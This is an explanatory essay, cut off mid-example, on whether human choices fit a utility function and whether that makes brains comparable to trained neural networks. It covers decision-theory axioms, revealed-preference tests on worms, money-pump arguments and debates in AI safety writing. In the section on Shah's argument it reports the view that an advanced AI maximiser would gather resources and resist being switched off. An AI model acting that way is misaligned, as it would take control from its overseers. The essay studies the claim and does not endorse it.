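# Whether human brains maximise a utility function, and whether that makes them comparable to optimised neural networks

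## The argument and the terms it relies on

To optimise something is to adjust it until some quantity is as large or as small as possible. Engineers make artificial neural networks this way. A network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of the network's error. Many economists and some neuroscientists similarly describe a person as choosing so as to maximise a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the person prefers. Some people use the similarity between these descriptions to draw a conclusion about minds and machines, in an argument with four steps.

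1. A neural network optimises an objective.
2. An observer can describe a human brain as maximising a utility function.
3. Two systems that both fit a description as optimisers do not differ deeply in that respect.
4. So optimisation is only a superficial difference between neural networks and human minds.

Writers usually make the argument in reply to the complaint that a network "only" optimises while a person thinks. Most defend one of its four steps and take the rest for granted. Someone can accept all four and still hold that brains and networks differ in other ways, such as how much data they need to learn.

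### Who has advanced it

Paul Werbos, in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence* (2006), put a utility function at the base of a theory of the mammal brain. Werbos, then at the US National Science Foundation, had developed an early form of backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributes to a network's error. "ADP" stands for adaptive dynamic programming, a family of methods by which a machine learns to choose well over time. The methods approximate the solution of the Bellman equation:

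$$J(x_t) = \max_{u_t} \frac{\langle U(x_t, u_t) + J(x_{t+1}) \rangle}{1+r}$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $u_t$ is the action, $U$ is the utility function and $r$ is a discount rate. The angle brackets mean an average over what might happen next. The value of a situation is the utility that the best action brings now plus the value of the situation that follows, discounted for delay. Werbos's model of the brain has one network that selects actions, another that predicts the environment and a "critic" that learns to estimate $J$. The utility function, which determines which results count as better, is "the foundation of the system as a whole".

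Werbos also answered the objection that people do many stupid things. On this theory, brains learn to act approximately optimally with limited computing resources, so they never reach perfection. That is reasonable, but it lets a defender attribute any bad choice to a limited brain that is still learning. This makes the theory hard to test on choices alone, so the evidence would have to come from inside the brain.

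The same chapter recounts that in the early 1970s a neuroscientist objected to Werbos that the model invited people to think of brains in human terms. The neuroscientist added that physicists too know the universe to be maximising "a kind of utility function" without treating it as a person. Werbos took this remark as support, arguing that if optimisation can organise physics, it could organise neuroscience too. To the question of whether physics really works that way, Werbos answered "Partly so". In classical physics one can derive the motion of particles and fields from a single quantity, the Lagrangian, totalled over space and time. The actual motion only has to make this total stationary, which means that a tiny change in the path leaves it almost unchanged. A stationary total can be a maximum, a minimum or neither. The comparison supports step 2 but weakens step 3, because a thrown stone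 also fits this sort of description and few people would conclude that it resembles a mind.

Other writers base the comparison on learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2016 proposal that evolution has equipped the brain with many specific cost functions, measures of error that might train different parts of the cortex. On this view, a person has no single utility function, and the brain resembles a neural network because its parts learn by reducing errors, whether or not the person's choices maximise anything.

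Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an accessible version of the argument, disputes the claim that a language model is "just" a predictor of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Alexander describes both brains and AI systems as products of nested optimisation. Evolution shaped the human genome, the genome provides learning algorithms, and the most powerful of these, on Alexander's account, adjusts the brain to predict its next sensory input. For AI systems, companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of sensory prediction. The objective at either level need not appear in the resulting thoughts. A person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, even though selection for reproduction shaped their brain. The comparison is only as sound as predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by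 correcting its predictions. Alexander also allows that the algorithms will differ and that some differences may matter.

On online forums about rationality and AI, defenders of step 2 make a broader claim, that a utility-based model fits any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce. The model assigns 1 to the action the agent is about to take and 0 to every other action. Defenders value the model's generality because it lets them compare humans and machines in the same terms. Opponents on the same forums argue that applying utility functions to humans does harm. They concede that some immensely complicated utility function could model a person's preferences, but point out that countless other models could too. They think the useful question is which model predicts well and carries the fewest assumptions that mislead intuition. In their view, utility functions suit the design of an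 AI system that ought to have stable preferences, but describe people badly because people's preferences are not stable in that way.

Step 2 also has academic defenders. *The Utilitarian Brain* examines the free energy principle, the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce roughly one quantity, surprise. It finds that versions of the theory without a separate notion of utility fail to explain behaviour in some tasks, including "bandit" tasks, where a player must learn by trial which of several options gives the best reward. This is a reason to include utility in a model of decisions, but showing that the brain contains a matching quantity would take further evidence.

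Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, often take step 2 as a working assumption. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the thesis that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. They find it in several standard methods of training AI systems on human choices. "Approximately" usually means that a person is more likely, but not certain, to choose a better option, and a single parameter sets how often they choose the best one. Tan and colleagues reject even this softened form of the thesis, partly because human departures from the optimum are systematic and so do not behave like random noise. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers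 in the field and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in, a habit they attribute to the influence of economics.

### The terms

A preference is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preferring one option to another as considering it "more desirable or choice-worthy". Someone who would rather have tea than coffee has a preference, however much or little they like either.

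A utility function assigns numbers to the options in such comparisons, for example 2 to tea, 1 to coffee and 0 to water. These numbers do not have to exist anywhere in the drinker's head. The reference entry *Utility function* gives the example of a buyer whose visible choices can fit two slightly different figures for how much chocolate ice cream is worth to them equally well, though the buyer may not represent either figure mentally.

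Expected utility extends the idea to choices with uncertain results. It is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if one chooses $A$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. Their order is the same as before, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, and the advice flips. Under uncertainty, then, the gaps between the numbers matter as well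 as their order.

Werbos uses an example about dinner to show how choices can reveal those gaps. Many people would choose a guaranteed hamburger over a coin flip between steak and nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and steak has utility 1, the coin flip has utility 0.5, so the hamburger must have a utility above 0.5 for them. A full set of choices determines the utilities in this way only if the choices follow certain rules of consistency.

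Expected utility theory can be a normative account of how people should choose or a descriptive account of how they do choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a predictive use, in which the theory correctly predicts people's choices even if it misdescribes the psychology behind them. A theory that works only in this last way gives an as-if description, in which the person behaves as though maximising something. The stronger, mechanistic claim is that the system contains a quantity that causes its choices or its learning. Step 2 does not specify which of these is meant.

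The remaining terms come mostly from machine learning. An objective function is any quantity that a process of learning, search or selection pushes up or down. A commuter who tries different routes to shorten the journey has travel time as an objective. Raschka, in *What is the difference between a cost function and a loss function*, uses it as the general term for quantities to push up, such as fitness or total reward, and quantities to push down, such as average squared error. A loss function is an objective that measures error, so the process pushes it down. For a darts player, it could be the distance between the dart and the bullseye.

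Reward is a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from scores. The reward is the score for what just happened, like the biscuit a dog gets for sitting. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "if the sky is grey, take the umbrella". Someone can follow that policy without knowing how much they dislike getting wet. Textbooks sometimes list "utility function" and "reward function" as different fields' names for an objective function, which makes it easy to move from step 1 to step 2 without noticing that the subject has changed.

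### Four meanings of "maximises"

The statement that a system maximises something can mean any of these:

- Its behaviour fits a utility function.
- It computes a value for each option and picks the highest.
- Its learning improves an objective.
- A process that selects for an objective produced it.

Suppose an office canteen serves two dishes a day out of soup, pasta and salad, and Ruth always takes the one nearer the door. The kitchen always puts soup nearer the door than pasta, and pasta nearer than salad, so every choice she makes fits a utility function that assigns 3 to soup, 2 to pasta and 1 to salad. But she doesn't compare the dishes. She started taking the nearer one by accident on her first day and has never revised the habit.

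Suppose instead that Ruth scores both dishes out of ten and picks the higher, but each dish's score depends on the other dish on offer. She scores on a whim, and experience never improves her scoring. Soup gets 7 against pasta's 6, pasta gets 7 against salad's 5, and salad gets 8 against soup's 6. Ruth computes values and picks the highest every day, but no fixed set of numbers for the three dishes fits her choices, because soup would have to outrank pasta, pasta would have to outrank salad, and salad would have to outrank soup.

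Or she might choose her lunch on impulse, with each drowsy afternoon leaving her slightly less inclined to choose the same lunch again. Over a year the drowsy afternoons become rarer, so her learning improves an objective, even though she never compares her options when she chooses. While her inclinations are changing, she may choose soup over pasta one week and pasta over soup the next, so no fixed ranking fits her choices. Nobody selected this habit from a set of alternatives, either.

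Finally, imagine that a catering firm tries twenty lunch rotas in twenty offices, keeps the one that wasted the least food and hands it to Ruth, who obeys it. The rota has her take soup over pasta on Mondays and pasta over soup on Thursdays. A process that selected for low waste produced her behaviour, while Ruth ranks nothing, estimates nothing and learns nothing. If her colleagues eat differently from the people in the trial, her rota may not even keep waste low. (Evolution shaped Ruth in every version, so the selection at issue is selection of her lunch habit.)

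All this assumes that soup is the same outcome whatever the day and whatever else is on offer. If a critic may count "soup on Monday" and "soup on Thursday" as different outcomes, they can find a utility function for every one of these Ruths. The forum claim that a utility model fits any agent comes from this freedom to redefine outcomes.

Daniel Filan argues in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that a system does not necessarily optimise a quantity just because the quantity would be much lower without it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is only a rigid object that someone shaped for that purpose. Filan's liver is a harder case, because it is complex and Filan's bank balance would collapse without it. It still seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of bank balances. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) uses the bottle cap example too, and holds that whether a system is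 an optimiser depends on the algorithm inside it, so behaviour alone does not settle the matter. This criterion is hard to apply. In a later review of the bottle cap post, Filan knew of no definition that would let someone inspect a system's workings and tell whether it optimises.

Steps 1 and 2 often use different meanings. Step 1 is nearly true by definition if it concerns learning, since training changes the weights so that the loss falls, but it doesn't cover what the network does once the weights stop changing. Step 2, as economists usually put it and the forum writers defend it, is about behaviour that fits a utility function. In this common form of the argument, step 3 treats how networks learn and how an observer can describe people's choices as a single property.

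Some versions of the argument are better because they compare like with like. Werbos claims that brains, like the machines in the theory, compute values and learn to improve them. Alexander compares learning in brains with learning in AI systems, and evolution with the companies that design those systems. These versions are riskier, though, because discoveries about the inside of the brain could refute them. A defender can avoid that risk by claiming only that the behaviour of both systems fits some utility function, but that is also true of a bottle cap's behaviour.

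## When a set of choices has a utility function

The claim that someone's choices fit a utility function can be informative, unlike the same claim about a bottle cap, if an observer decides in advance what counts as the same outcome. Only some patterns of choice then fit a utility function. Mathematicians and economists have worked out which ones do, both for preferences between gambles and for purchases.

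### The axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard result about gambles in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain cup of tea is a lottery that gives tea with probability 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces the result through four axioms:

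- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Someone who cannot rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo, and who is not indifferent either, violates this axiom.
- Transitivity: if the person likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, they like tea at least as much as water.
- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is good enough to beat B, and some other gamble between them is bad enough to lose to B. Most people prefer two pounds to one pound, and one pound to death. Continuity implies that they would swap a certain pound for two pounds plus some minute risk of death. That sounds reckless, but people cross busy roads to save a pound on groceries.
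- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails", since the two gambles differ only on heads.

The theorem is that a person's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that, for any lotteries $L$ and $M$,

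$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{o} L(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_{o} M(o)\,u(o)$$

Here $L \succeq M$ means the person likes $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $L(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $L$. The sums are expected utilities.

An observer can find a person's utilities by offering gambles. Suppose Maya likes tea best, then coffee, then water. The observer gives tea a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0, and asks her to choose between coffee for sure and a gamble that yields tea with probability $p$ and water otherwise. She takes the gamble when $p$ is close to 1 and the coffee when it is close to 0. Somewhere in between, say at 0.7, she is indifferent, so coffee has a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets the observer replace coffee with that gamble wherever coffee appears. An even chance of coffee or water becomes a 0.35 chance of tea, and 0.35 is also its expected utility. Every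 lottery over the three drinks can be reduced to some chance of tea in this way, and Maya prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

The choice of 1 and 0 for tea and water was arbitrary. If $u$ fits Maya's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. In the earlier umbrella example, taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 5 and leaving it had 4. Doubling all the utilities and adding 3 turns these into 13 and 11, and the walker still takes the umbrella. Preferences do fix the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. On every scale that fits Maya's preferences, the gap between coffee and water is 0.7 of the gap between tea and water. But we can't use her preferences alone to compare her 0.7 with anyone else's.

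This construction derives utilities from preferences. It would therefore be circular to explain Maya's preference for coffee over an even chance of tea or water by citing coffee's utility of 0.7, because the observer derived 0.7 from preferences of that sort. The theorem holds whether her brain contains a matching quantity or only a set of consistent habits, so Levine describes such a person as behaving "as if" they were maximising expected utility.

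### Friedman's billiards player

The economist Milton Friedman defended as-if theories in the 1950s with the example of an expert billiards player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the equations of motion, measures the angles by eye and solves the equations in an instant. Friedman did not think players do this, but he trusted the prediction because anyone who failed to reach roughly the same result, by whatever method, would not be an expert. He argued similarly that a firm may set its prices by habit or by chance, but firms whose prices happen to maximise returns will grow while the others lose resources, so economists can treat the survivors as though they had calculated their prices.

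Friedman also considered the leaves on a tree, which are arranged roughly as though each leaf were seeking as much sunlight as it could get. Leaves don't actually seek sunlight, but they grow more densely where there is more of it. Friedman found this explanation more attractive than the as-if one because it belongs to a theory that covers more phenomena and has survived more tests.

The same preference applies to billiards once conditions change, for example if someone tilts the table slightly. A player who really solved equations could add the slope and carry on, whereas a player who relied on practised strokes would miss until they had practised again. Someone predicting shots only on level tables can ignore this difference, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether two players, or a brain and a network, work in the same way.

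### Testing actual purchases

Shoppers rarely state their preferences between lotteries, but economists can test their purchases for consistency if they assume that more of a good is better than less. When a shopper buys bundle $x$ although bundle $y$ cost no more, the choice reveals that $x$ is at least as good as $y$ to them. If $y$ cost strictly less, the choice reveals a strict preference for $x$, because the shopper could have bought $y$ and spent the difference on more goods. These comparisons can form chains, so if $x$ is revealed to be at least as good as $y$, and $y$ at least as good as $z$, then $x$ is revealed to be at least as good as $z$. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if such a chain reveals $x$ to be at least as good as $y$, the shopper never buys $y$ at prices where $x$ would have cost less.

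Suppose someone buys 2 apples and 4 oranges on Monday, when apples cost £1 each and oranges £2. On Tuesday apples cost £2 and oranges £1, and the same person buys 4 apples and 2 oranges.

| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 oranges | Cost of 4 apples and 2 oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | £10 (bought) | £8 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | £8 | £10 (bought) |

On each day the buyer spent £10 and could have bought the other day's bundle for £8. Monday's purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for Monday's bundle over Tuesday's, and Tuesday's purchase reveals the reverse, so the choices violate GARP.

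In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is exactly the right test. A finite set of purchases passes GARP if and only if there is a utility function, increasing in every good, that each purchase maximises within its budget. Afriat showed that this is the same as being able to find a utility $U_i$ and a positive number $\lambda_i$ for each purchase $i$ so that, for every pair of purchases,

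$$U_j \leq U_i + \lambda_i\,(p_i \cdot x_j - p_i \cdot x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the bundle, $p_i$ is the list of prices, $p_i \cdot x_j$ is the cost of bundle $j$ at those prices, and $\lambda_i$ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to the buyer at the time. For the fruit buyer, Monday's prices give $U_2 \leq U_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and Tuesday's give $U_1 \leq U_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding these inequalities gives $0 \leq -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive, so no utility function of this kind fits both purchases.

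One careless purchase in a hundred is enough to fail the test, so Afriat proposed a measure of how far a buyer falls short, now known as the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, the economist multiplies every budget by the same fraction and counts a bundle as rejected only if the buyer could have afforded it with the smaller budget. The CCEI is the highest fraction at which the contradictions disappear, so a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. With 90% of the £10 budget, the fruit buyer could still have afforded the £8 bundle with money to spare, so the contradiction remains. At 80%, the £8 bundle costs the whole budget, so the buyer might be indifferent between the two bundles and the contradiction disappears. The fruit buyer's CCEI is therefore 0.8, which economists usually interpret as meaning that the buyer wasted up to 20% of their money.

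A high score is informative only if the test was hard to pass. When a buyer spends each budget in full, two choices can violate GARP only if the budgets cross, meaning that each allows some bundle the other doesn't. No violation is possible if one budget is just larger than the other at the same prices. Researchers therefore also calculate how often a buyer who chose at random would pass. Passing even a hard test establishes less than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does, because it shows only how the buyer ranks bundles and not their attitude to risk.

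### A worm that passes

Economists have tested whether the choices of children, adults and patients with brain damage satisfy GARP. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) ran the test on a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The goods were two species of bacteria. Worms grow quickly on one and slightly more slowly on the other. A vacuum clamp in a small chip held each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of liquid, each carrying one of the foods, so that its head could swing freely between them. For 12 minutes, electrodes recorded each contraction of the worm's throat, which swallows one mouthful.

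These contractions played the role of money. If a stream is half as dense, the worm needs twice as many contractions to swallow the same number of bacteria, so the food's price doubles. A contraction used in one stream can't be used in the other. By changing the two densities, the researchers created seven budgets with different prices. They tested trained worms, which had spent about a day on a plate with both foods, and untrained worms, which had not.

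Worms ate more of a food when it was more concentrated. They generally favoured the better food, but used most of their feeding contractions on the worse one when Katzen and colleagues diluted the better one enough. Neither the trained nor the untrained worms violated GARP. The researchers also simulated 100 million data sets from the measured averages and their errors to check that measurement error had not hidden a violation, and they found none.

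However, the test was very easy. The researchers calculated that worms choosing at random would pass it 87% of the time. They then turned to a standard set of 11 budgets that random choosers pass only 6% of the time. They predicted the worms' choices on these budgets from a curve fitted to the first experiment, without testing any worms on them. The predicted choices passed with a probability of at least 0.98, which is good evidence if the curve holds at the new prices. Each worm in the experiment also faced only one of the seven budgets, so the researchers could not check whether an individual worm chose consistently across budgets. They tested the average choices of groups of 6 to 28 worms, and we don't know whether any individual worm would pass.

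In separate experiments on plates and in a small maze, Katzen and colleagues compared normal worms with *cat-2* mutants, which have much less dopamine. Training strengthened the normal worms' preference for the better food but made no detectable difference to the mutants, although a further check found that the mutants spent as much of their time on food as normal worms did. Dopamine therefore seems to matter for acquiring or expressing learned food preferences. The researchers did not test the mutants' choices against GARP, so the result does not show that consistent choice needs dopamine. A mutant with weak preferences could still choose consistently. Dopamine's wider role in worms' food choices is also unsettled. Millet and colleagues, in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, studied how worms discount food that is hard to eat. A reviewer pointed out that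 *cat-2* mutants showed no effect, while mutants lacking a particular dopamine receptor did.

Katzen and colleagues also proved that following a simple rule guarantees that a worm passes GARP. The rule is that the share of contractions the worm spends on the better food never falls when that food becomes relatively easier to get. When two budgets cross, the worm's choices can contradict each other only if it eats less of the better food under the budget where that food is relatively easier to get. But under that budget, a worm following the rule spends at least as large a share of its contractions on the better food, and each contraction brings in more of it, so it must eat more. With only two goods, every violation of GARP involves a contradictory pair like this, so the rule excludes them all. The fruit buyer did the reverse, spending 20% of the budget on apples when they were cheap and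 80% when they were expensive. The rule isn't necessary for passing GARP, since at least one human participant in another experiment passed without following it.

A worm can follow this rule with a simple mechanism. It swallowed at about the same rate in both streams, and its preference showed in how long its head stayed in each. The researchers suggest that sensory neurons lengthen or shorten each swing of the head depending on which side has the better food. If that effect grows steadily with the difference between the two sides, the worm will pass GARP without assigning a number to either food. Katzen and colleagues looked for such a number in one pair of sensory neurons, called AWC. These neurons responded when the food changed from better to worse, but their activity did not track utility, preference or any of the measures of food value the researchers tried. Other neurons might, so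 this is only weak evidence that the worm has no internal scale of value.

One of the journal's reviewers doubted that Katzen and colleagues had tested a choice between two goods. The worms might only be detecting how much of a single attractive odour each stream contained, in which case the experiment would have worked just as well with one food at two dilutions. The reviewer also objected that the worms had no fixed budget and did not know how long the experiment would last. The researchers replied to the first objection that worms swallow an unfamiliar food more slowly than a familiar one, so they must be able to tell the two apart. They replied to the second that the theory requires only a trade-off, which the chip imposed, and that the worms need not be aware of it. Both replies are reasonable, but if the reviewer was right about the odour, passing the test requires even less of a nervous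 system than the study suggests.

It is also unclear what the worms were maximising. A worm that maximised its total food, its intake of the better food or its growth would have kept its head almost entirely in one stream, but most of these worms ate a mixture. They may have preferred variety, or they may have been checking the other side for something better. Katzen and colleagues allow that the worms may have been unable to stop a swing of the head in time. In that case, the utility function that fits their choices partly describes the mechanics of their head movements.

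### Whether people ought to be consistent

When a shopper's choices violate GARP, an economist can conclude that the theory misdescribes the shopper or that the shopper made a mistake. Calling it a mistake requires a reason why people ought to obey the axioms. The best-known is the money-pump argument, which aims to show that a person who breaks an axiom could end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

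In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson imagines an academic who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the prestige is worth the small loss of money, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the academic also prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because $1,000 is a lot of money. The academic therefore pays the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less.

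An academic who knew the dean's plan could escape by stopping at the assistant post. They would foresee that if they took the associate contract, they would then pay to get the full professorship back, and they like the full professorship minus a payment less than the assistant post. Gustafsson answers by moving the payment to the start. The dean now offers to let the academic pay a small sum, keep the full professorship and hear no more offers. If they refuse, the dean offers the associate post for free, and if they refuse that, the assistant post for free. If they refuse everything, they keep the full professorship without paying.

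The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the assistant post because they prefer it to the full professorship. The middle offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and they would take the associate post. The opening offer is then a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus a small payment, and they prefer the latter. They know the whole plan, yet they pay for a post they could have kept for free. This is a strong argument against preferences that run in a circle.

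The case for completeness is weaker. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), describes someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg does not settle the matter, as it would if they were indifferent. They might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar even though neither trade went against their preferences.

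Their preferences did not require either trade, though. Thornley proposes that such a person adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album, because they had already given up the egg and the dollar. Thornley argues that this policy defeats every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and never requires the person to act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades.

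Gustafsson describes a longer series of offers that does force a loss, but the argument depends on the assumption that only the options still open should affect a choice. On that assumption, the egg and the dollar are sunk costs once they are gone, and it is a mistake to take them into account, as Thornley's policy does. Ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice, but here remembering the earlier offer prevents a certain loss without giving up anything the person cares about, so it is hard to see why it would be irrational.

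This dispute matters because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Someone who violates continuity might also pay a penny to avoid a risk of death, however small. That may be foolish, but they get a lower risk in return, so they suffer no certain loss. Gustafsson accepts that the argument for continuity is therefore only "almost a money-pump argument". Thornley examined the theorems that some AI safety writers cite and found none that guarantees losses to every agent that does not maximise expected utility, contrary to those writers' claims. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, contains no claim about losses.

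Even a sound money-pump argument would not show that consistency is worth the effort. Levine suggests that competition may weed out agents whose preferences others can exploit, but that depends on how often anyone tries to exploit them. Gustafsson does not claim that money pumps are likely to arise or that consistent preferences are useful. A person whose preferences about sugar in coffee run in a circle may never meet anyone like the dean. Gustafsson also argues that completeness does not require a person to hold a ready-made opinion on every possible pair of options. A calculator can work out any sum on request without storing them all, and a person could rank options in the same way. Still, a method that never contradicted itself over a lifetime of different choices could take a great deal of time and effort, and it might be easier to correct only the inconsistencies that cause trouble.

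Tan and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They think engineers can build useful AI tools whose preferences are coherent within a task, even if no single utility function covers everything the tools do. They consider maximising expected utility insufficient because the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so someone who consistently preferred more toothache to less could obey all four axioms.

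## Why some utility function fits any behaviour

An observer who may redefine outcomes freely, as with Ruth's lunches, can find a utility function for anything that behaves.

### Dewey's construction

Dewey (2011), in a draft of *Learning what to value*, gave a short proof of this. Dewey was comparing designs for very intelligent AI systems and wanted to know whether all systems that maximise a utility function share some pattern of behaviour. They do not, because every agent is such a system. Call the agent's policy $\pi$. It gives the action the agent takes after any history, where a history is the full sequence of the agent's past actions and observations. Now define

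$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ gives at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent's own behaviour always earns 1 and any departure from it earns 0, so the agent maximises $U$ perfectly.

A robot whose motors were wired to a random number generator would twitch on the floor, and it would maximise the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. Likewise, a robot that never moves maximises a function that assigns 1 to keeping still.

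A single departure has to reduce the total to 0. If the function instead awarded one point for each correct action, an agent might score more by departing once, say to step back from a cliff edge, and then collecting points for years.

Critics on the forums where people discussed the proof compared it to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Someone has to run the agent, or a copy of it, to find out which action gets the 1, and by then the number is redundant. Defenders replied that a machine could simulate the agent, assign 1 to the simulated action and then take whichever action scores highest. Such a machine would be a utility maximiser by definition, and it would behave just like the agent. The defenders are right that a maximiser can imitate anything, but this doesn't show that the original agent computes utilities or help anyone predict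 what the agent will do next.

### Shah's argument

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction against a common argument about advanced AI. Writers in this field call an agent coherent if its choices satisfy axioms like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. According to the argument, others can exploit an incoherent agent, so a very intelligent system would correct any incoherence that humans could spot, and to them it would look like an expected utility maximiser. Many people think such a maximiser would be dangerous, because it would gather resources and resist being switched off to achieve its goal.

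Shah accepts that the system would look like an expected utility maximiser, but so does the twitching robot, as does a program that always picks the option labelled "A". Neither gathers resources or resists anything. Shah does not formally define "goal-directed", but uses it for behaviour that seems aimed at bringing something about. Since all behaviour maximises some utility function and some behaviour is not goal-directed, a system can maximise a utility function without having goals.

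The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes consistent preferences, which an observer can test by asking an agent to choose between many lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes. But someone who only watches the agent live through a single history never sees it face exactly the same choice twice, so they can never show that its choices are inconsistent.

Shah concludes only that the axioms alone cannot show that a system will be goal-directed. Shah still expects people to build goal-directed systems, because people want machines that get things done. A system that explicitly stored a utility function would probably be goal-directed too, since a function that fits in storage has to be fairly simple. Both reasons rest on facts about engineers and machines rather than on the axioms. Shah's argument is logically correct, and most of the replies accept it. They try to narrow down which utility functions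 should count, or to show that coherence matters in some other way.

### Restricting what counts as an outcome

An obvious restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, and not on its history. Consider a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. They end up where they began with $150 less, so their preferences are circular if only location and money matter. A utility function that depends on the whole trip can still fit this behaviour, because the traveller may have enjoyed the tour.

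Restricting utility to snapshots of the world makes incoherence possible, but it also excludes some sensible preferences. An author may want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot can establish whether this has happened, because records can be lost or forged. A pianist who wants to play a whole piece would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. The theorem does not require utility to depend on snapshots, so anyone who adds the restriction needs a separate argument for it.

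It also has two loopholes. The first is that a function that assigns the same number to every state fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. An observer can rule out widespread indifference, but must judge how much is too much. The second is that a twitch leaves traces, such as scuffs on the floor, so a sufficiently detailed snapshot contains a record of the twitching. One proposal is to treat two outcomes as different only if someone might plausibly care about the difference. Nobody cares which random order the robot twitches in, so no permitted function can single out the order that occurred. This works only because the observer has assumed something about what people and other agents care about.

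Richard Ngo, who broadly agrees with Shah, sees a more basic problem. The theorem concerns an agent's preferences at one moment, between mutually exclusive outcomes with known probabilities. Most of these preferences are hypothetical, because only one outcome ever occurs. Real agents act repeatedly over time and have to guess the probabilities, so an observer must extend the definition of coherence to apply it to their behaviour. Ngo finds that the natural extensions fail, because defining utility over states makes reasonable people like the pianist count as incoherent, while defining it over whole histories makes everyone count as coherent. This objection applies to people as much as to AI systems, so anyone asking whether human behaviour is coherent first has to specify what the utility function is defined over.

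### Requiring a shorter description

Another reply is that the utility function should be simple, but this would not exclude every agent that lacks a goal in the ordinary sense. An agent that responded arbitrarily to every possible history would need a table of responses larger than the universe, so any real agent must follow a more compact rule. However, "1 for twitching, 0 for anything else" is also a compact rule, and the robot that satisfies it still has no such goal.

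Ronny Fernandez improved on this by proposing that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by modelling the system as a maximiser of expected utility. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot's behaviour. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of each possible movement and selects the one with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, the utility description can be the better one. An observer who knows only that the program plays to win can anticipate many of its moves by looking for good ones, whereas working through its code by hand would take far longer.

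The chess example uses a different standard from program length, namely what is easiest for a particular observer. Shah objects that many people can best predict their laptop by imagining that it wants something, and they should not conclude that it will take over the world. Fernandez answers that a mouse is also goal-directed without being a threat, so danger must depend on how well a system pursues its goal. That answers the point about danger, but the laptop example still shows that a standard based on ease partly measures the observer's ignorance. Program length is the better standard, although it depends somewhat on the programming language.

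Judging descriptions of behaviour by their length makes the claim that someone has a utility function testable. Suppose Omar makes 20 choices, each between two of four drinks: tea, coffee, juice and water. If we already know which pair he faced each time, we can record each choice with one bit (a 0 or 1), so a list of his choices takes 20 bits.

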